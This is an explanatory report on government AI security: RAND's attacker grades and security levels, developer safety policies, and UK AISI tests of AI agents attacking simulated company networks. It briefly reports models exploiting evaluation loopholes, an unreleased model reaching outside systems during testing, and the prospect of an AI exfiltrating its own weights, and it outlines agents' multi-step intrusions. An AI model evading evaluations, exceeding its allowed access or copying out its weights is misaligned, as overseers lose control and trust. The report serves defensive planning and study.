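# What "AGI-level security" would mean for a government: attackers, layered defence and the limits of comparison with human teams

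## What a government would be protecting

"AGI-level security" is an informal name for the protection that AI systems would need once they reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It is not an established standard, so no auditor can certify a data centre to it, and two officials who both ask for it may want different things. *Lock down the labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness about espionage against AI companies, uses the phrase to mean roughly security that would hold against the full effort of a major power's intelligence service. The phrase could also describe a defence against attackers who use AGI, or against an AGI that its own operators cannot control.

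Any security plan needs a threat model, which is a statement of what needs protection, who might attack it, and how. For an AI system, the most valuable thing to protect is usually a file.

### Model weights

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Computers set these numbers during training by adjusting them repeatedly as the model processes huge amounts of text, images or other data. When a user asks a question, computers encode it and use the weights to calculate an answer.

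Good weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could prevent theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both were frontier models, meaning they matched or exceeded the most capable models of their time. The product of that spending, and of the data and research behind it, is a set of weights that fits on a few disks.

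A thief pays almost none of this cost. According to RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure that developers choose before training, and it tells a computer how to arrange the weights. A thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a US cent for about 750 words.

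Theft also removes the safeguards. A company that offers a model over the internet can screen requests, keep records and close accounts. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines avoids these controls, and can train the copy further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy, since it has no access to the thief's disks and every duplicate works as well as the original. This has already happened on a small scale. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

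Some developers publish their weights on purpose. As RAND observes, guarding particular copies then has no value, so anyone worried about how a model could be misused has to resolve that concern before publication.

Frontier models take up terabytes, which helps the defender because a transfer that large is easier to notice and block than a short document. How much it helps depends on how the owner has set up the network. A two-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to copy out over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and about six months over one limited to one megabit per second. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) called copying the weights trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. Few people need such access, though. Most employees need only the model's answers, so a company can give them an interface that resists copying of the file.

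A design idea is much harder to keep secret. A model's architecture is short enough to memorise, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs, so any of them can take it elsewhere. Training data is also hard to keep secret, because developers often scrape it from public websites or buy it from firms that sell it to others.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because of this difference. It judged them the most valuable target and the one a company had the best chance of protecting. *Lock down the labs* puts more emphasis on methods. Nobody can steal the weights of an AGI that does not yet exist, but AI companies are already working out how to build one, and Situational Awareness treats those methods as secrets that need protection now. The argument about timing is a good one, but how much it matters depends on the thief, because a method is useful only to someone who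 also has the computing power, data and staff to train a model with it. A criminal gang would get little from it, but a rival state with large data centres might save years. A plan aimed at such a state should therefore cover the methods as well, even if they will always be harder to protect than the weights.

### Theft, tampering and sabotage

Security engineers usually describe what they protect in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, and the clearest breach of it is the theft of a model's weights.

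Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without permission. Suppose a defence ministry uses a model to check software for flaws, and an intruder changes the weights so that the model overlooks one particular flaw. No files are missing and the model still performs well on everything else, so the tampering could go unnoticed for a long time. An attacker might get a similar result by planting material in the training data instead.

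Availability means that the system works when its users need it, which sabotage aims to prevent. War on the Rocks (2025), a publication on defence and foreign policy, reported a finding by the firm Gladstone AI that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse data centres. The figure is one firm's estimate, although War on the Rocks says Gladstone had extraordinary inside access. The same Gladstone report warned that Chinese-made components could give an attacker both a hidden way in and a means of sabotage.

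A government should check which of these harms a given standard covers. RAND's 2024 study acknowledged that integrity and availability matter, but covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A company that meets the study's benchmarks has therefore shown some protection against theft, but not necessarily against tampering. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by Nevo, the study's lead author, is broader and calls for a national programme against "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage".

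The goals can also conflict. Disconnecting a model from every outside network makes theft much harder but cuts off customers who use it over the internet. RAND assumed that commercial developers need to keep their models online and that this limits how far they can isolate them. A government that builds a model for a few hundred analysts in one building has no such customers and could accept much stricter isolation.

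### Three meanings of "AGI-level security"

The most literal meaning of "AGI-level security" is protecting an AGI from theft or tampering. In this sense, the attackers may be entirely human. For theft, the closest published measure is RAND's scale of five security levels, the highest of which is meant to defend against the most capable state attackers.

"AGI-level security" could also mean security that withstands attackers equipped with AGI. The asset could then be anything on a network, such as tax records or power grid controls, and the defender need not own any AI. Attackers have already begun to use weaker systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks had grown, with AI companies' own analyses showing that malicious actors and groups associated with states use it to assist their operations. Those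 analyses do not by themselves show how much more damage attackers can do with AI. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less-resourced adversaries in particular, which would give governments more attackers to plan against.

The phrase can also mean guarding against an AGI that acts outside its instructions. Such a system does not have to break in, because its operators have already given it passwords, data and permission to act. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities.

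A security measure that works well for one purpose can be useless for another. For example, requiring two officials to approve any copying of a model's weights makes it harder for a spy or a bribed employee to steal them. But the rule wouldn't help if a pensions office let the same model update its records and the model changed accounts that nobody had asked it to touch, because no one would have copied the weights. Nor would it protect a hospital's network from a foreign intelligence service attacking with its own AGI.

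The dangers are still connected, because a thief could use a stolen AGI in the next attack, and an AI system sending its own weights to an outside computer would be an insider theft. A government that asks for "AGI-level security" in a contract or a law would do better to name the asset and the attacker it has in mind.

### Owner, protector and defender

What a government can do also depends on whether it owns the AI system or uses someone else's. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, introduced a generative AI hub called GenAI.mil in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Some advisers want the state to go much further. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to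 acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

A government has far more control over a model it owns than over one it subscribes to. An owner holds the weights, hires the staff and decides who may enter the building. According to AI Frontiers, a state project might require purpose-built data centres with armed guards and no outside connections, as well as background checks that can take months or years. Nevo told the publication that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models, and that a project would need the highest RAND level only if it was critical to keep out a rival state's top-priority operations. When an agency subscribes to a company's model, the company may keep the weights, and the agency mainly decides what information to give the model and what to let it do.

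A government may instead be protecting private developers, who hold the model weights that a foreign intelligence service would want. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports RAND's finding that preventing theft by motivated states may be impossible without government help. The United States has accepted at least the general aim, since an executive order of June 2026 made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). But a government in this role has to work through companies it does not own. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

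Every government also defends its own networks, whether or not it has any stake in AI. Under the June order, agencies are also to give priority to the cyber defence of national security systems, the Department of War's information systems and those of civilian agencies, according to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A defender controls its own computers but not the model an attacker uses, which might be a stolen copy, a published one or the attacker's own.

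A single theft could involve a government in all of these roles. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that US federal agencies use, the US government would have failed to protect the developer. The thieves could then use the stolen copy to attack government networks, and could study it at leisure for weaknesses in the agencies' version.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

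Recent US government documents may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". President Trump signed an executive order requiring the change on September 29, 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the text reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must use the new wording in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes keep the old wording, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations or contracts, so both terms remain in use.

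For now, the order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, so a system acquired the new label without becoming any more capable. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that would significantly exceed human abilities in many ways, as TechRadar noted in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The official meaning may change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition.

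Agencies adopted the term quickly. The AI topic page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and shows a modification date of September 30, the day after the signing. At NASA, senior officials pressed staff to speed up the change, according to internal documents and recordings cited by Dinner in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). On November 13 the Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's existing programmes continued, and the Marine Corps had already told its personnel that the new name does not change rules on security, privacy and procurement, The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

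Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advancing AI. According to TechRadar, its remit includes cybersecurity and how AI companies report breaches.

The vocabulary may spread beyond government. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies listed on US stock markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. A binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

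## Choosing the attacker to plan against and the level of protection

Once a government knows what it wants to protect, it has to decide how strong an attacker to expect. Measures that stop a lone criminal may hardly slow a foreign intelligence service, but most organisations would find the measures that might stop such a service too costly and disruptive. The security levels usually used to describe this choice come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, takes its name from these levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes Claude, also refers to them.

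### Grades of attack and levels of protection

RAND sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, skill, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. A system at the security level with the same number, SL1 to SL5, should withstand attacks of that grade.

| Grade of attack | People and skill | Time | Budget | Access and infrastructure at the start | Matching level of protection |
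|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; an insider already has significant access | SL3 can likely stop them |
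| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 | One could plausibly claim that SL5 stops most of them |

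The figures are rough upper limits on a continuous scale, and an attacker at each grade can do everything that attackers at lower grades can. The figures describe human teams, so the head-counts can mislead when the attacker is an AI system.

The grades apply to operations, not organisations. A skilled criminal group that attacks thousands of companies at random is running an OC2 operation, but if it spends months on one company, the operation belongs in OC3. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. The OC4 estimate fits one of the few public figures, a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. So a planner who knows that a foreign state is interested in a model also has to judge whether the state would make stealing it a top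 priority.

Money explains less of the difference between the grades than it seems to. At the top of their ranges, OC3 and OC4 operations both have $100,000 per person. The OC4 team is larger and works for longer, and it is backed by a state that can intercept communications and protect its members from prosecution. RAND pointed out that states build their tools once and use them many times, so one more operation costs much less than developing the tools did. A defender who considers only the cost of mounting an attack from scratch will underestimate state attackers.

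OC3 is an odd grade because it covers both a disgruntled employee and a criminal gang. The employee may have no hacking skills, but a senior researcher already has access to things that the gang would need months to find. RAND grouped the two because a company has to spend about as much to defend against either. RAND's example of an SL3 system includes the measures needed against both.

RAND also described what a system at each level might look like. A company gets much of SL1 by using modern software and a good cloud provider. For SL2, it has to apply ordinary good practice everywhere and keep the weights on a few monitored servers. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, who remain one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access, so it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and gives most staff an interface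 that makes the weights hard to copy.

The higher levels interfere much more with daily work. At SL4, a company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centres. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

### Scoring the routes to a theft

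RAND interviewed 32 experts to decide which measures belonged at which level. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four had previously worked at such companies. Six were government specialists in national security, six were security experts from industry and two studied insider threats. The group included more people who knew AI companies well than people likely to have seen a state's most ambitious operations from the inside.

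RAND then listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting out-of-date software. Others involve bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's product, reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, or sending armed men into the building. RAND included a route if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. It also included newer routes, some of them specific to AI, when most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge.

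Each route received a score from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. An operation succeeds if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if it does not complete the theft. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever defence the route is meant to overcome. They are therefore not the odds of stealing a model from a well-defended laboratory.

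Two of the routes show how the scores work. One is to find and exploit a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it:

- An OC1 attacker scores 1 and an OC2 attacker scores 2.
- An OC3 attacker scores 4, a 60 to 80 percent chance of success.
- OC4 and OC5 attackers score 5.

Money probably accounts for part of the jump between OC2 and OC3. RAND's example of such a cost estimate is $500,000 to buy or develop a flaw that would let an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. That is 50 times the budget of an OC2 operation, but a criminal syndicate with $1 million could afford it. A state may already have several such flaws.

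The other route is to get an agent hired by the target, which RAND calls candidate placement:

- OC1, OC2 and OC3 attackers all score 1.
- An OC4 attacker scores 3, a 40 to 60 percent chance of success.
- An OC5 attacker scores 5.

Bribery differs, since an OC3 attacker already scores 4. Criminals can apparently bribe an employee much more easily than they can plant one who has the right qualifications and will wait years for access.

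RAND used these scores to assign each measure to a security level, choosing the lowest level whose matching attacker scored more than 1 on the route that the measure blocks. By that rule, defences against zero-days start at SL2 and defences against planted employees at SL4. A company at SL3 runs a programme to detect insider threats, because OC3 includes bribery and angry staff, but it has not necessarily prepared for a trained agent who did well at the interview and has done nothing suspicious since.

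Candidate placement is one of eight routes that RAND considered likely infeasible for anyone below OC4. The others include secretly weakening an encryption method, reading signals from equipment, defeating the physical locks and hardware that guard a system, and pressuring a company through investors or other powerful people. RAND scored a ninth route, military takeover, above the lowest score only at OC5. A company that has dealt only with criminals may never have thought about any of these routes.

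The cut-off is crude, though. A route with a score of 1 could still work almost one time in five, and RAND warned that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If ten independent operations each had a 20 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Real attempts on one company are not independent, because the defender learns from those it detects, but a planner who expects many attempts still should not treat a score of 1 as "impossible".

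The scores for strong attackers are also much less certain than those for weak ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do but disagreed about OC4 and OC5. They gave similar answers on ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on spying, physical entry and supply chains. They agreed that nobody knew what attackers could do with attacks specific to AI.

The experts were split in the same way about defences. They agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about details of SL3. For the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A government that orders "SL5 protection" is therefore ordering something that the experts do not agree is achievable.

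If the scores are wrong, they are probably too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret, but a developer has a much harder task if its own country's intelligence services attack targets at home. Unlike other readers of the study, governments may hold classified evidence about the undisclosed attacks, and they could use it to rescore the 38 routes for the adversaries they actually face.

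### Linking a model's abilities to its protection

AI developers have to make this choice repeatedly, because each new model may be worth more to a thief than the last. Many have adopted what Anthropic calls conditional, or if-then, commitments, in which they describe a dangerous ability in advance and say what safeguards they will introduce if a model acquires it. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies. Nine of them defined ability thresholds, and all except the Korean company Naver covered the security of model weights.

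These policies involve two adversaries that are easy to confuse. A threshold usually describes the person the model could help, such as a science graduate who wants to make a biological weapon, while the security level has to match whoever might steal the model. The graduate could hardly steal a frontier model's weights, but a state could, and might then leak them or lose control of them. So a threshold based on what a graduate could do with the model can still call for protection against states.

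#### Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026. At its lowest threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new weapons, and for models that automate research in fields, including AI, where fast progress could threaten international security.

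Anthropic would consider the threshold for AI research crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI is progressing at twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen under those conditions. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

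Doubling the pace is a demanding test because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

A model with these abilities would interest the most powerful states, and Anthropic includes them among the attackers to plan against. It wants developers to make a strong argument that stolen weights would not significantly help anyone to cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state. The recommended level, SL4, does not quite fit that aim, because it covers leading states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones, which require SL5. However, Anthropic also says that security should match the strongest plausible attacker who is not bound by a credible safety agreement, which could require more than SL4.

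In a larger change, Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes SL4 part of a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their safeguards, those with the weakest protection would set the pace. It has promised to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

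The problem is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep training models. For a government, this means that a leading developer has named the level of protection it thinks necessary but has not committed to reaching it by any date. Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and complete logs of its important AI development work. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public record of changes to the policy that the research projects had begun by April 2026.

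In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy so that ASL-3, the security standard it was then preparing to apply, no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Someone who read only the policy's main text could easily have missed the change.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

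OpenAI uses two main thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical one could create a danger with no real precedent. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. The timing matters because a thief can copy a model's weights before its release. METR quotes OpenAI as also requiring "appropriate security controls" during the development of High models. That phrase does not specify an attacker, so by itself it does not commit OpenAI to SL3 or SL4.

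OpenAI has already had to prepare for the higher threshold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and promised stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework, which it acknowledged was out of date. It was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test.

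In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It said the older framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. An official who wants to know what OpenAI has promised should therefore read both and check the date of each.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR reviewed, has separate thresholds for misuse, for AI research and for models that act against their developers' intentions. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns models that could help attackers with low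 to medium resources. This again describes who might use the model and doesn't specify how capable a thief Google DeepMind should expect.

METR found that the twelve companies generally commit to protecting more dangerous models from increasingly sophisticated adversaries. Those adversaries may include states, but a government should not assume so. It can ask the developer to name the highest grade of operation that its protection should stop at each threshold, and any kinds of insider that the protection does not cover. An answer such as "OC4, excluding employees recruited by a foreign service" would be far more informative to an official than "state-of-the-art security".

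### Newer frameworks for SL3 and for research methods

The 2024 study gave examples of systems at each level, but RAND said these were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is closer to a checklist for the middle of the scale. It proposes 262 controls against organised crime and insider threats, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures issued by NIST, the US standards agency. Many government security teams already use that catalogue, so they would not have to learn a new system.

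The controls address 31 routes that RAND rated as highly feasible, close to the 29 of 38 routes that scored more than 1 for an OC3 attacker in the 2024 scoring. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them step by step in six to 12 months, which makes SL3 a realistic requirement for a contract signed this year, at least for a developer with a competent security team. SL3 is still not sufficient, because the controls target criminals and insiders, not a state's standard operations.

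*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, covers the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five grades of attacker. Methods are harder to guard than weights because people carry them in their heads. The study identified 44 routes by which methods could leak, including casual conversations, conference talks and a glance at someone's screen. Participants rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest grades of attacker.

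The methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, the computing power required for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement halves three times in two years, so a thief who obtained two years of unpublished progress could match a result with an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise need.

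The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and separate parts of the network. The two highest levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers used to discussing ideas freely would feel these restrictions every day, and a company might lose some of them to a competitor with looser rules.

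An organisation can choose different levels of protection for its weights and methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But someone who obtains the weights can learn part of the method from them, so strong protection for a method also requires suitable protection for the models that use it.

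### How well protected developers are now

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack article, puts the security of frontier AI companies at broadly SL3, which would be enough against criminal syndicates and insiders but not against attackers with greater resources. It also warns that the abilities of the newest AI systems may now rival those of some of the most sophisticated attackers. If both judgements are right, the companies' defences were not built to stop the states that their assets would attract.

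The estimate gives a whole group of companies one grade, and its accuracy depends on what they disclose. Some disclosures support the estimate. In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it said were already in place. They included requiring more than one person to approve any access to the weights, a programme against insider threats, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. RAND lists very similar measures at SL3.

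Other evidence suggests that the grade may be generous. RAND gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider whom SL3 should stop, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in 2025. On paper, then, even a company that had fully met ASL-3 could have fallen short of SL3. A plan for reaching SL3, published in August 2026, also suggests that RAND's researchers did not think every developer had already reached that level.

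None of this evidence comes from an independent test of a named company against the full list of controls. A government would be safer to treat SL3 as an optimistic estimate for the leading developers, and to assume less about the others until they can show otherwise. The estimate also doesn't cover methods. On those, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most frontier developers might already be applying many of the measures at the lower levels.

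### Choosing a level for a model that could automate AI research

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer tells its government that a model due in a year may be able to do most of its research staff's work. The developer believes its security meets SL3. The government has to decide what protection the model should have when training ends.

The government should first settle who would want to steal the model. A criminal gang might steal it to sell, and SL3 should usually stop that. A rival state with large data centres would have a much stronger motive, because it could run thousands of copies to speed up its own AI research. Few other thefts could change the balance between the two countries so quickly. The government should therefore plan against OC5, which implies SL5, because the rival might not leave this theft to a routine OC4 team. Anthropic's recommendation of roughly SL4 is better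 understood as a minimum for a model of this kind.

SL5, the highest level, will not be available in time. It takes years to reach, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets a target of 2028 or 2029. The standard's first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take the longest to prepare. Even if the developer had started when the draft appeared in March 2026, the model could exist for a year or more before the protection was ready. A developer that had not yet reached SL3 would need up to a year just to reach that level.

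RAND generally advises organisations to finish one level before they spend heavily on the next, but says those that need to move up several levels within a few years should start immediately on the measures that take longest. In this case, the developer would start planning an isolated facility and vetting its staff in January 2027, while closing any gaps in SL3 and working towards SL4. The government could help with vetting and provide intelligence about likely attackers.

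That still leaves a period when the model is more valuable than its protection allows for. The developer could delay the training run, or train the model but use it only in a small, isolated facility, with no customer access. If the government finds neither option acceptable, it should at least record that it is accepting the risk of a top-priority theft, and for how long.

The developer may also find out too late that it has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. A rule that delays construction until a model has clearly crossed the threshold would therefore start it years late. Long preparations need to start earlier, for example when the developer forecasts that the next model or the one after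 it might cross the threshold.

Too low a level of protection could lead to a permanent loss, since the owner cannot recall a stolen copy. The thief would gain the finished model and, in this case, a research workforce. The developer might not know about the theft, because many intrusions by states go unnoticed for years, and it could keep making decisions believing it was ahead.

Too high a level is also expensive, and it can hurt productivity and collaboration. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would do so. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. If a model is meant to speed up research, heavy restrictions on the researchers could cancel much of the benefit. They might also let a less careful competitor take the lead, which Anthropic fears could happen if one company acts alone.

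A simple calculation can compare the two errors. If the higher level costs an extra C and a theft would cause a loss L, the higher level is worth buying when it reduces the probability of theft by more than C divided by L. With invented figures of $2 billion for C and $100 billion for L, a reduction of two percentage points would break even. Nobody can measure the real probabilities, and experts disagree about OC5, so the reduction could be large or close to zero. But the calculation shows why a government might reasonably pay for protection that is far from certain to work.

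Too much protection is also easier for a government to correct than too little. If the model turns out to be less capable than expected, the developer can relax its rules and use the isolated facility for something else. But if a test reveals an unexpected ability, the developer cannot build such a facility within weeks. This favours starting early on preparations that are slow but reversible, even while the final level of protection is still in dispute.

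Finally, the government would have to choose a level of protection for the methods used to train the model. Keeping them at ISL2 while the weights moved towards SL5 would make little sense, though it might suit a company whose methods were already widely known. A rival with enough computing power could build its own automated researcher from a good description of how the first one was made, and a single employee could pass on that description in conversation.

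## Where comparison with human teams breaks down

RAND's grades include the number of people attacking, up to 1,000 at OC5, and Thiergart and colleagues use the same figure in their draft standard for SL5. Headcount is a good measure of human attackers because it implies other limits on what they can do. Experts are scarce, so few organisations can assemble 1,000 of them. They need wages and sleep, they spend part of their time keeping one another informed, and most of them fear arrest. A team of fixed size can also make only a few attempts at once.

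Someone who runs 1,000 copies of an AI model avoids some of the limits of a large human organisation, but also lacks some of its advantages. The phrase "the equivalent of 1,000 hackers" is therefore less precise than it sounds.

### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence about AI attackers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking control of all of it. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

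The attacker in these tests is an agent, a model with tools for running commands and reading the results. Its goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected database. To do that, it has to find flaws, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). No model can process that much text at once, so the software running it condenses the agent's earlier work as the attempt proceeds.

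In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Ten attempts are too few to show that the underlying success rate doubled. A model with a 45 percent chance of success on each attempt would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, so some improvement is likely.

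The improvement need not have been large. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30 percent chance of finishing would require a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). Raising that rate to 98.4 percent would double the chance of finishing to about 60 percent. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a few unreliable steps can decide the outcome of any long attack.

Nobody defended the network in these tests. The agent started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

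AISI has since built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

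Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, its administrators and its researchers. The agents started with a network connection but no passwords. They had to take control of the research systems by obtaining the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

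This network had automated protection on its machines, but again no security team watched it or responded. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protection, which did not work well in the simulation. A router error made the task easier than intended by letting the agents pose as machines inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack.

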